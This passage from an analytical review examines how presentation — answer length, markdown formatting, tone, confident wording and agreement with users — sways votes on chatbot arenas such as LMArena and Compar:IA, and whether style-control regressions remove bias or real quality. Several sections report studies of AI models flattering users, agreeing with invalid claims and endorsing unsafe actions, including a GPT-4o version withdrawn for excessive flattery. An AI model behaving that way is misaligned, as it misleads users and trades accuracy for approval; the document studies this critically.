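The size of a standard deviation also differs between sites, because it depends on how much the answers on each site vary. One standard deviation in length may be a hundred tokens on a site where every model writes at about the same length, and a thousand on another. The coefficients also depend on which other features are in the regression. Compar:IA's length estimate controls for type-token ratio, which Arena's regression does not include.

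The answers had also changed, from an average of 269 tokens in Arena's early data to a median of 691 in Compar:IA's. Extra length goes with winning mostly among short answers, so one would expect a higher length coefficient in 2024 even if voters on both sites had identical tastes. A fair comparison would fit one regression to both sites' votes, with the same features in the same units.

### Length as information

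Extra words may win votes because they usually carry extra content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, turned this idea into a formula for the perceived quality of an answer:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The study estimates it with conditional entropy, which measures how much varied content an answer contains for a given question. Longer answers usually have more information mass, but repeating a paragraph adds none.

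In the main tests, GPT-4 judged altered GPT-4 answers against ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times won less than half the time, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. GPT-4 preferred answers written under instructions to be detailed 65.8% of the time, and those written under instructions to be concise 16.0% of the time. For a panel of 25 technology workers familiar with language models, the figures were 61.6% and 10.8%.

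Longer answers were not always better. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers within fixed length ranges, and compared the answers from each range with the same set of ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length in words | Judge's preference over the ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

The longest answers had the highest information mass but did worse than answers of about 700 words. The proposed explanation is that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. This is plausible, but the study defines desirability as the probability that a judge accepts the answer, so any loss by an informative answer can be attributed to low desirability. The formula would explain more if desirability were measured independently of the judge's verdict.

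Entropy also doesn't measure accuracy. A paragraph of varied, confident errors scores as high as a paragraph of facts, and voters who don't check may credit both. Information mass can therefore explain why longer answers attract votes, but it doesn't show that they are more useful.

The main prediction fits the Compar:IA results, where length matters much more among short answers and varied wording matters more among long ones. A reader who already has two pages gains more from new points than from more words.

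### Experiments that hold content fixed

Ordinary votes cannot separate the effect of formatting from that of content, because the better-formatted answer usually also differs in what it says. To isolate formatting, Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers for each kind of formatting and made a copy of each answer with only that formatting removed. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with lists 75.8% of the time. However, the study's evidence about human preferences comes only from ordinary votes.

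Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed human raters similar pairs. GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Arena. It then rewrote each answer to be longer, with instructions to change nothing else, and rewrote that version to be shorter again. The raters compared the two rewrites, so any general improvement or loss from rewriting should not favour either. Three paid raters in the United States and Britain judged each pair, and the majority decided. A separate set of pairs compared structured answers, such as numbered lists, with plainer ones.

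People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of cases. About 90 pairs produced a clear majority, which gives a margin of error of around ten percentage points, so the preference for shorter answers is real. Reward models, which are trained to predict human choices, picked structured answers 89.5% of the time, and human raters favoured them about as often.

This experiment lengthened answers with deliberate padding, whereas longer answers in an arena usually have more to say, so the length result does not necessarily contradict the arena data. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that voters reward additional content and dislike padding, which is roughly what Hu and colleagues found with repeated text. The result for structure supports the view that a visible layout can win votes by itself.

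The experiment has several limitations. Its questions were single sentences in English, and its raters had instructions to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify each choice in writing. Arena voters get no such instructions, so the raters may well have given formatting more weight than arena voters do. A model that rewrites an answer as a list may also tidy its reasoning, so the two versions may differ in more than format. The appendix also prints the wrong instruction for turning structured answers back into plain ones. It repeats the one for removing flattery, probably through a copying error, which makes it harder to check what the raters compared.

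The test also treats structure as a single feature, so it cannot show whether bold text, headers or code blocks would win votes separately. LMSYS hoped in 2024 to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for arenas to vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. They predicted that if bold text and headers work as signals, adding or removing them would change more votes after a single exchange than after several.

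## Enthusiasm, confidence and flattery

A program can count the words and bold passages in an answer, but a person or another model has to judge whether it is cheerful, confident or flattering. These traits are easy to confuse. Flattery includes both praising users and agreeing with them. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and clearly wants to. "Fun idea! It might be risky, though" is cheerful, but it is not confident and barely flatters him. "Don't do it" is confident but neither cheerful nor flattering. "Your plan seems reasonable" flatters him by agreeing, but its tone is calm and rather cautious.

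Voters who like one of these traits need not like the others, and the evidence for each comes mostly from different studies.

### How Arena measures tone

In April 2025, LMArena published sentiment control, which adds emoji counts and tone to the style-control regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads each conversation and gives the chat model's side one of five tone labels. "Very positive" means extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" means calm and factual, and "very negative" means strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic. The classifier has instructions to ignore the user's messages and how pleasant the subject is, so a warm reply about a funeral can count as positive.

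LMArena's own examples show how hard it is to isolate tone. The "very positive" example answers a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. It calls the question "delightful", uses emoji throughout and adds a long, unhedged account of the actor's life with the dog. The "negative" example is a condescending answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. It gives the answer as seven instead of one, so a voter who rejected it may have objected more to the error than to the tone.

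The regression can account for the emoji and the length of such answers. It has no measure of praise, confidence or accuracy, so the tone coefficients may include some of their effects.

### What a cheerful tone is worth

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The table shows how often an answer with the tone on the left beat one with the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
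|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

These win rates are not adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers. Taken at face value, a 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points on Arena's scale, which would be a very large reward for enthusiasm. LMArena fitted the regression once with all the features and once with only emoji and tone.

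| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

The coefficient for a very positive tone is about the same as the one for headers and less than an eighth of the one for length. But every conversation has exactly one tone label, so the tone coefficients are meaningful only relative to each other. The very positive coefficient is 0.054 higher than the neutral one. If that is the full effect of changing the label, the change would add about 9 points and raise an even chance of winning to 51.4%.

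The effect is somewhat larger if LMArena standardised the labels, as it probably did with length. Its size would then depend on how common each tone is, which the post does not report. If 30% of answers were very positive and half were neutral, and the tones of the two answers in a battle were unrelated, the change would be worth about 14 points, or a 52% chance of winning. Whether or not the labels were standardised, most of the 98-point lead comes from something other than tone.

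Arena notes that positive sentiment keeps a strong effect even without the formatting features in the regression. This is a weak test, because when length and formatting are left out, the tone coefficients can include their effects. The gap between very positive and neutral grows from 0.054 to 0.088 without those controls, so 0.054 is the better estimate of what tone adds.

LMArena reports that controlling for sentiment, length and formatting together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised the rank of Claude 3.7. Because the control combines all three factors, the drops from the raw ranking cannot be attributed to tone alone.

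The emoji coefficient is about zero. Taken literally, one standard deviation more emoji would lower a model's score by less than a point. LMArena did not publish a regression with emoji but no tone labels, and the tone labels may have absorbed some of the effect, since emoji help make an answer look cheerful. This could be why Compar:IA's regression, which has no tone label, shows a small positive association for emoji, though the two sites' coefficients are not directly comparable.

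### Why "very negative" answers can win

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where a model that insults the user beats one that deflects. The classifier doesn't take the user's message into account, so it gives requested and unrequested insults the same label. Because both models in a battle answer the same prompt, battles between a very negative answer and a milder one are likely to come from prompts that invite harshness.

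The published example of a very negative answer suggests another explanation. A user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct, and someone who asks a trick question may well prefer it to a politer answer that accepts the false premise.

Other research supports the idea that voters reward models for doing what they ask. For *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two answers in 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024. It judged one answer more offensive in only 70 of them, but by the study's figures the more offensive answer won about 87% of the time. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), which uses a neural network to find recurring features in seven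 preference datasets, reports that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

Arena goes further and concludes that voters tend to prefer emotional answers, positive or negative, to dry ones. Its win rates don't support this for negative emotion. Neutral answers beat negative ones 64% of the time, and the exception for very negative answers may come from a small group of unusual prompts. The post doesn't report the number of battles for any pair of tones.

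### Tone in other preference data

Tone also has little influence in HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot replies that Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that whether a worker chose a reply had a correlation of 0.017 with its sentiment and −0.007 with its politeness markers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Joyful replies were slightly more common among those chosen, and angry replies were slightly more common among those rejected.

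This analysis could easily miss a modest effect. The correlations appear to pool replies to every kind of prompt, and sentiment probably varies more between replies to different prompts, such as a request for a joke and a message about a bereavement, than between two replies to the same prompt. Tone was also not varied at random.

Oprea and Bâra argue that features with weak individual effects can still matter in combination. They added four features to a reward model, and its score for telling chosen replies from rejected ones rose from 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The four features were length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt, so the improvement is not evidence about tone or politeness.

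Preferences also depend on the audience. *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, whereas annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them. PRISM contains conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, with feedback from a demographically diverse group.

### Comparing the traits in the same votes

Findeis and colleagues tested 40 traits on their 10,000 Arena conversations, which makes it possible to compare tone, confidence and flattery in one set of votes. For each trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer that showed more of it, or marked no difference. The study then calculated a "strength":

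strength = (2 × win rate − 1) × share of comparisons with a difference

The win rate is how often people preferred the answer with more of the trait. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and it stays near zero for a rare trait even if that trait nearly always wins. The last column of the table lists win rates calculated by reversing the strength formula. The calculation uses rounded figures, so the values for rare traits could be off by several percentage points.

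| Trait | Comparisons with a difference | Strength | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident statements | 43% | 0.10 | 62% |
| More factually correct | 30% | 0.11 | 68% |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | 27% | −0.05 | 41% |
| More polite | 42% | 0.01 (not significant) | 51% |
| Friendlier tone | 36% | 0.02 | 53% |
| Compliments the question | 17% | 0.02 | 56% |
| Agrees more with the user | 11% | 0.04 | 68% |
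| Refuses to answer | 7% | −0.05 | 14% |

Friendliness and politeness made almost no difference. Enthusiasm had a strength of 0.03, and emoji had a strength of zero even though the study made no adjustment for tone. Paid annotators seem to care more about politeness, which had a strength of 0.15 in PRISM and 0.14 in MultiPref, a dataset that combines the judgements of experts and non-experts.

These figures are correlations. Findeis and colleagues did not adjust them for the models' identities or for length, and a model judged each trait. They are most useful for rough comparisons between traits.

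### Confident wording

Confidence predicted Arena votes far better than friendliness did. The more confident answer won about 62% of the time, and the answer that admitted more uncertainty won about 41%.

This fits an earlier experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), which generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity and had people annotate them. The annotators preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also affected their judgements of errors, so the number of errors they noticed partly reflected how sure the text sounded. The study found that preference scores capture many kinds of error but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

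The error-marking result suggests that asking arena voters to look for mistakes would not fully remove the advantage of confident wording, because the wording affects which mistakes they find. The experiment is also better evidence of cause than any correlation in votes, since the researchers varied the wording themselves. However, the evidence is weakened by the possibility that a model told to sound more assertive may also change what it says.

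Confident answers may deserve part of their advantage in Arena's votes, since a model that knows the answer has less reason to hedge. Answers that Gemini judged more factually correct won about 68% of the time. But Gemini found a difference in confidence more often than in correctness, so the two traits have nearly the same strength across all the comparisons. Gemini may also have mistaken confident statements for correct ones, as the human annotators of 2023 apparently did.

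The preference for confidence also appears in PRISM, where its strength is 0.10, as in Arena, and in MultiPref, where it is 0.06. The penalty for admitting uncertainty is −0.05 in Arena but close to zero in the other two datasets. Some of Arena's penalty may come from refusals and evasive answers, which its voters strongly dislike and which often include an admission of the model's limits.

Readers benefit from a calibrated model, meaning one that is confident when it is right and doubtful when it is likely to be wrong. Voters have little chance to reward calibration in a single battle, because checking for it takes many answers and knowledge of which were correct, so warranted doubt can look like weakness.

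Training on human preferences could therefore make models sound surer than they should. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* offered preliminary evidence of this. More recent models show no uniform trend. Findeis and colleagues compared three of them with GPT-4o on 333 prompts each, this time with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more confident than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.29), Claude Opus 4.7 was somewhat more confident (0.13), and GPT-5.3-Chat was not distinguishable from it (−0.07). This comparison can't show whether GPT-4o was already overconfident.

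### Praise and agreement

Arena's tone label does not measure agreement with the user. A reply can count as very positive if it cheerfully explains why the user's business plan will fail, or as neutral if it calmly endorses the user's conspiracy theory. The tone coefficients therefore cannot show whether sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) wins votes.

Praise and agreement are also distinct. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate conversations on two nine-point scales, one from very critical to very flattering and the other from clear disagreement to strong agreement. Across 30 tasks, the chatbots averaged above the midpoint on both scales. The study's main measure was whether the chatbot gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it. These results describe how chatbots behave, not what people reward, but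 they show that a chatbot could be sycophantic through its choice of arguments without complimenting the user.

In the votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, agreeing with the user was much more strongly associated with winning than praise was. The answer that complimented the question more won about 56% of the time, while the one that agreed more with the user won about 68%. The 68% figure may partly reflect refusals, if Gemini counted them as disagreement. It also includes agreement both with users who were right and with users who were wrong.

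### Sycophancy in Arena votes

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers, makes that distinction. The researchers sampled Arena conversations and kept 12,759 in which the user made at least one claim. Gemini 3 Flash Preview classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable or one of three other categories, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 answers, this grading method matched the majority verdict of three of the study's authors 92% of the time.

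In the study, an answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and as inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid one. The table compares winning and losing answers.

| Measure | Winner higher | No difference | Loser higher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeability | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Inappropriate agreement | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% | +2.0 |
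| Inappropriate pushback | 2.2% | 91.5% | 6.3% | −4.1 |

In just over half the battles, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. When only one answer was inappropriately agreeable, it won 55% of the time. With nearly 13,000 votes, neither advantage is likely to be due to chance.

Voters punished unwarranted criticism more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. When only one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, it lost 74% of the time. Wrongly challenging a user is a sound reason to vote against an answer, but this pattern also creates an incentive to agree when it is unclear whether the user is right, because objecting risks more votes.

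The results also depend on the type of claim and on how open the user seemed to disagreement. The next table gives some of the agreeability gaps. A positive number means more agreeable answers won more often than they lost.

| Kind of claim | Agreeability gap |
|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 |
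| Valid, user not open to disagreement | +21.8 |
| Invalid, user open to disagreement | −3.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and mostly found where agreement is often appropriate. The Arena results only partly support this. The largest published Arena gap is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, where a good answer would push back. This gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because the paper reports only categories with more than 100 comparisons, and one barely above that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The gap also rises with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

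The negative figure in the last row is more encouraging. When users made an invalid claim but seemed willing to hear disagreement, the more agreeable answer did slightly worse, so some voters apparently reward correction.

Two other datasets give different results. The overall agreeability gap is 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers act as users, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study differences in values. For invalid moral claims, the gap is −2.3 points in Community Alignment and +23.4 in Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more explicitly about values. The datasets also contain different kinds of claims and users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

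The study does not adjust for the answers' length or for which models wrote them, so these differences may explain some of the gap. Meta trains chat models, so it has an interest in whether human feedback is blamed for sycophancy. However, it has released its code, and two additional graders gave results in the same direction.

### How people respond to flattering answers

Earlier work had found a similar but less specific pattern. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma and colleagues labelled features of the replies in HH-RLHF and used a regression to predict which replies people chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise the result as people tending to prefer replies that matched their own beliefs. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that people and reward models often preferred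 a well-written sycophantic answer.

Cheng and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* (2026) tests for social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image rather than endorsing a factual claim. The test includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the forum decided they had, so a model that absolves the writer is flattering by the forum's standard. Cheng and colleagues also examined four preference datasets and found more social sycophancy in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. The differences were statistically significant but small, much like the 2-point gap in inappropriate agreement on Arena.

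A second paper by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, studied chatbots' advice about personal relationships. Chatbots endorsed users' actions more often than other people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Users could prefer and trust this sycophantic advice even though it made them less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot. A vote or rating collected straight after such an answer would record the user's approval but not the later harm.

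People don't always welcome flattery. In April 2025, the month LMArena published sentiment control, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI explained the withdrawal at the time and again in May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Findeis and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that feedback-based evaluation is too opaque, since it scores a model without showing which traits earned the score.

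The withdrawal doesn't show that flattery loses Arena battles, because ChatGPT's users knew which product they were using and could talk to it for days, whereas most Arena votes follow a single anonymous exchange. A compliment that seems pleasant once may become irritating with repetition. That would explain why votes slightly reward agreement even though the public complained about a flattering product, but none of these studies followed the same people from a first vote to long-term use.

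Arena's battles also leave out memory of the user, which many assistants have in ordinary use and which makes them more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models invented prompts designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a matching profile of the supposed user just before the prompt raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles were synthetic and unusually relevant to the prompts, so the effect is probably smaller in real conversations. Even so, a model could do well in anonymous battles and become more sycophantic when it has information about the user.

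### Where models' sycophancy comes from

If voters slightly prefer agreeable answers, training on their choices might make models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues tested this on three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They compared each model before and after preference training, the stage that teaches a model to give the kind of answers that people or other judges prefer. Before that stage, the models had learned from ordinary text and then from example answers to instructions.

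Yang and colleagues used three tests of sycophancy, which measured whether models dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or protected users' self-image. They found that the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It reduced the tendency to give up correct answers by more than 5 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3.

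OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference training and by another 11.7 in the next stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Someone who compared only the finished model with the version before preference training would see a rise of 13.9 points and might wrongly attribute all of it to human preferences.

This is good evidence that sycophancy can arise without arena votes or any other preference data. It is weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which have different training data and whose intermediate versions are not public. The experiment also didn't test models selected or trained specifically to win arena battles, where even a small reward for agreement could have a larger effect.

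## Whether style adjustment removes bias or quality

Style control lowers the score of a model that wins with long, heavily formatted answers. This corrects a bias in the ranking if presentation sways voters regardless of content. But if better models write fuller and clearer answers, the adjustment discards part of what makes them better.

The LMSYS example of step-by-step reasoning shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. If an answer that works through an arithmetic puzzle beats one that gives only the number, the vote doesn't show whether the voter liked being able to check the reasoning or just liked the length.

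### Why votes alone cannot decide

Suppose that a vote depends on the difference in length, z, and on the difference in something useful that nobody has measured, q, such as how well each answer explains its reasoning:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + βz + δq

Here β is the effect of length itself and δ is the effect of the unmeasured quality. Suppose also that an answer one unit longer is, on average, r units better in that respect. A regression that leaves out q will then estimate a length coefficient of roughly

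γ ≈ β + δr

Arena's 2024 length coefficient of 0.249 could be all β, all δr, or any mixture of the two, and every mixture fits the votes about equally well. If a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals', the adjustment subtracts about 43 points in each case (assuming the units described earlier). This is correct if those points came from length alone. If they came from the reasoning, the adjustment should subtract nothing, and if half came from each, it subtracts about 22 points too many.

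Including the models' identities in the regression doesn't separate the effect of style from that of quality. The model terms account for consistent differences between models, but the same model may explain its reasoning on one prompt and not on the next, and the answers that include an explanation will be both longer and better.

Whether style adjustment removes bias or quality depends partly on whether style is defined as a confounder or a mediator. A confounder is an outside factor that distorts a comparison, so an analyst would want to remove its influence. A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect, so removing it removes part of the effect. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that giving models a persona made their answers longer, and it treated length as a mediator because the persona had produced it. Similarly, if a model's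 ability leads it to write longer answers in an arena, length is partly a mediator of that ability. LMSYS acknowledged that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

### What the regression leaves out

Zilinskas and colleagues list several influences that their Compar:IA regression does not measure, including correctness, prompt difficulty and refusals. Each could make presentation look more or less persuasive than it is.

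If longer answers are more often correct, the length coefficient includes some of the reward for correctness. Refusals can also inflate the style coefficients. They are usually short and have little formatting, and Arena voters strongly dislike them, so a full answer that beats a refusal looks like evidence that voters prefer length and formatting, even if the voter cared about neither.

Prompt difficulty does not by itself favour either model, because both answer the same prompt. But a single length coefficient averages over hard problems, where extra length may be the working that leads to the solution, and simple questions, where it may be filler.

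Some evidence suggests that people do want longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants in PRISM. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. For these participants, the weight given to length partly reflected what they wanted from an answer. However, the models date from 2023 and their median answer had only 57 words, so extra length may have been more useful then than it is now.

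Chen and colleagues also draw on a theory of judgement in which readers use visible cues to infer qualities they can't observe directly, such as informativeness. A voter who takes length as a sign of thoroughness may be right in most battles but not all. Both explanations of the length coefficient could therefore be true, for different votes.

Measuring unique content separately from length could help distinguish padding from additional material. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) enters the two separately into its regression, using software to estimate how much of one answer the other already covers. However, this method could not show whether the additional material is correct.

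Style adjustment is also difficult when a model rarely writes short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that in length-controlled AlpacaEval, if a model always writes more than the baseline, nobody can accurately estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. Arena fills such gaps with a coefficient estimated from all models, which assumes that length has the same effect for each. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human and AI feedback, used a similar correction and called it imperfect because it depends on the regression accurately learning how length relates to preference. In Compar:IA's data, that relationship is much stronger among short answers than among long ones, so one coefficient will probably correct some models too much and others too little.

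A trait can be associated with winning in preference data even when adding it makes an answer less likely to win. In 2,500 pairs from a training dataset that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. When the researchers rewrote answers to add or remove jargon, people chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. The two sets of questions differed, and the rewrites may have exaggerated the jargon. But experts' answers probably contain both more jargon and better information, so a regression on the training pairs would attribute some of the value of that information to the jargon.

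### Checks within the Compar:IA votes

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that used more bold text, lists and headers had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 that fell to 0.46 after the formatting adjustment. The correlation could mean that strong models format more or that formatting inflates ratings. The ratings come from the same votes, so they are not an independent measure of model strength.

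The researchers then divided the models into three tiers by raw rating and fitted the regression within each tier. For each feature, the table shows how the odds of winning change when that feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Models' raw rating | Bold | Headers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | +13.5% | +13.7% | −5.4% |
| Middle tier | +12.2% | +1.0% | +8.8% |
| Bottom tier | +20.3% | +10.5% | +13.8% |

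Bold text is most strongly associated with human preference among the weakest models, which would make sense if formatting made up for poor content. But headers don't show this pattern, and weak models' tidier answers may also be more competent.

In a third check, the correlation between a model's average formatting and the change in its rating was −0.98. This confirms only that the adjustment penalises heavy formatting, as designed.

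### How far the ranks move

Style adjustment changes the rankings on Compar:IA a lot. Adjusting for the five formatting features alone leaves the ratings broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.985, but several prominent models move a long way. The full adjustment, which adds length and seven language measures, moves 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more.

| Model | Raw rank | Formatting-adjusted rank | Places moved, formatting only | Places moved, full adjustment |
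|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 | up 18 | up 43 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 | up 13 | up 28 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 | down 21 | down 33 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 | down 24 | down 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 | down 19 | down 48 |

The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of battles, so its changes do not start from exactly the raw ranks shown here.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues recorded the models' ranks with this style control on and off. These ranks use a different set of votes from the study's own, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

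| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Style adjustment makes the ranking more believable to anyone who expects OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium, an expectation based on other evaluations and prior beliefs. But it makes another result less believable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.90 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.33. Yet the raw ranking places Pro ten places below Flash, and the adjusted ranking places it fifteen below.

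### Comparison with outside benchmarks

A fairer test covers many models and uses scores that do not come from votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks of general ability, science, mathematics, reasoning and coding. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. If formatting only distorts the ranking, adjusting for it should bring the order closer to that of the benchmarks. The intervals in the last column show the uncertainty in the change from the raw to the formatting-adjusted ranking.

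| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw | Formatting-adjusted | Fully adjusted | 95% interval for formatting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
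| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

The formatting adjustment lowers the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero. The benchmarks share many of the same models and test related abilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The full adjustment lowers six of the seven correlations and raises the one for Aider Polyglot, a coding test with only ten matched models. All of these intervals also include zero.

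The test doesn't support the claim that style adjustment makes Compar:IA's ranking a better measure of technical ability. It can't show that adjustment makes the ranking worse either, and even a clear fall in the correlations with the benchmarks would be ambiguous. If the most capable models happen to use more bold text, voters' preference for bold text will raise the raw ranking's correlations even if it is unrelated to the quality of the answers. A clear rise after adjustment would also be ambiguous, because the benchmarks don't measure how easy an explanation is to follow. Adjustment could therefore remove credit for real clarity and still raise the correlations.

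The models that moved most on the public leaderboard, GPT-5.3, Mistral Medium 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, have no match in the Epoch Capabilities Index data, so the comparison with that index cannot show whether those moves were improvements. Even models with matching names may have had different system prompts or computing budgets in the two settings.

As a secondary check, the study compared its rankings with LMArena's raw and style-controlled rankings, both for all languages and for French alone. The formatting adjustment raised all four correlations by 0.008 to 0.072, but the intervals for these increases also include zero. Closer agreement with another arena would in any case show only that the two crowds' preferences had become more alike.

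### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas choose their controls in advance and publish the adjusted rankings beside the raw one. The difference between a model's raw and adjusted ranks would show how much its position depends on presentation, without implying that either rank is correct. They also want arenas to state what each adjustment removes and describe it as a design choice. These recommendations also apply to Zilinskas's own platform.

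Publishing rankings with and without formatting adjustments would suit different users. A company whose software strips out markdown doesn't benefit from a model's skill with headings, so it might prefer the adjusted ranking. Someone choosing a model for an ordinary chat window may care about the answers as they appear. However, developers could advertise only their best rank, though choosing the controls in advance would at least limit them to a few published versions.

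### An experiment that could settle it

An arena could test the effect of formatting by randomly showing voters the same answer either with its markdown or as plain text. Correctness, difficulty and refusals would then be the same on average in both groups. If the formatted version won no more often, the association between formatting and wins in ordinary votes would have come from better content, and style adjustment would be discarding quality. If its advantage matched the usual style coefficients, formatting itself would be causing the extra wins.

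The test doesn't need to be large. If voters compared the two versions directly and chose the formatted one 54% of the time, about 1,200 votes, excluding ties, would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Measuring the preference separately for each kind of task would take more votes.

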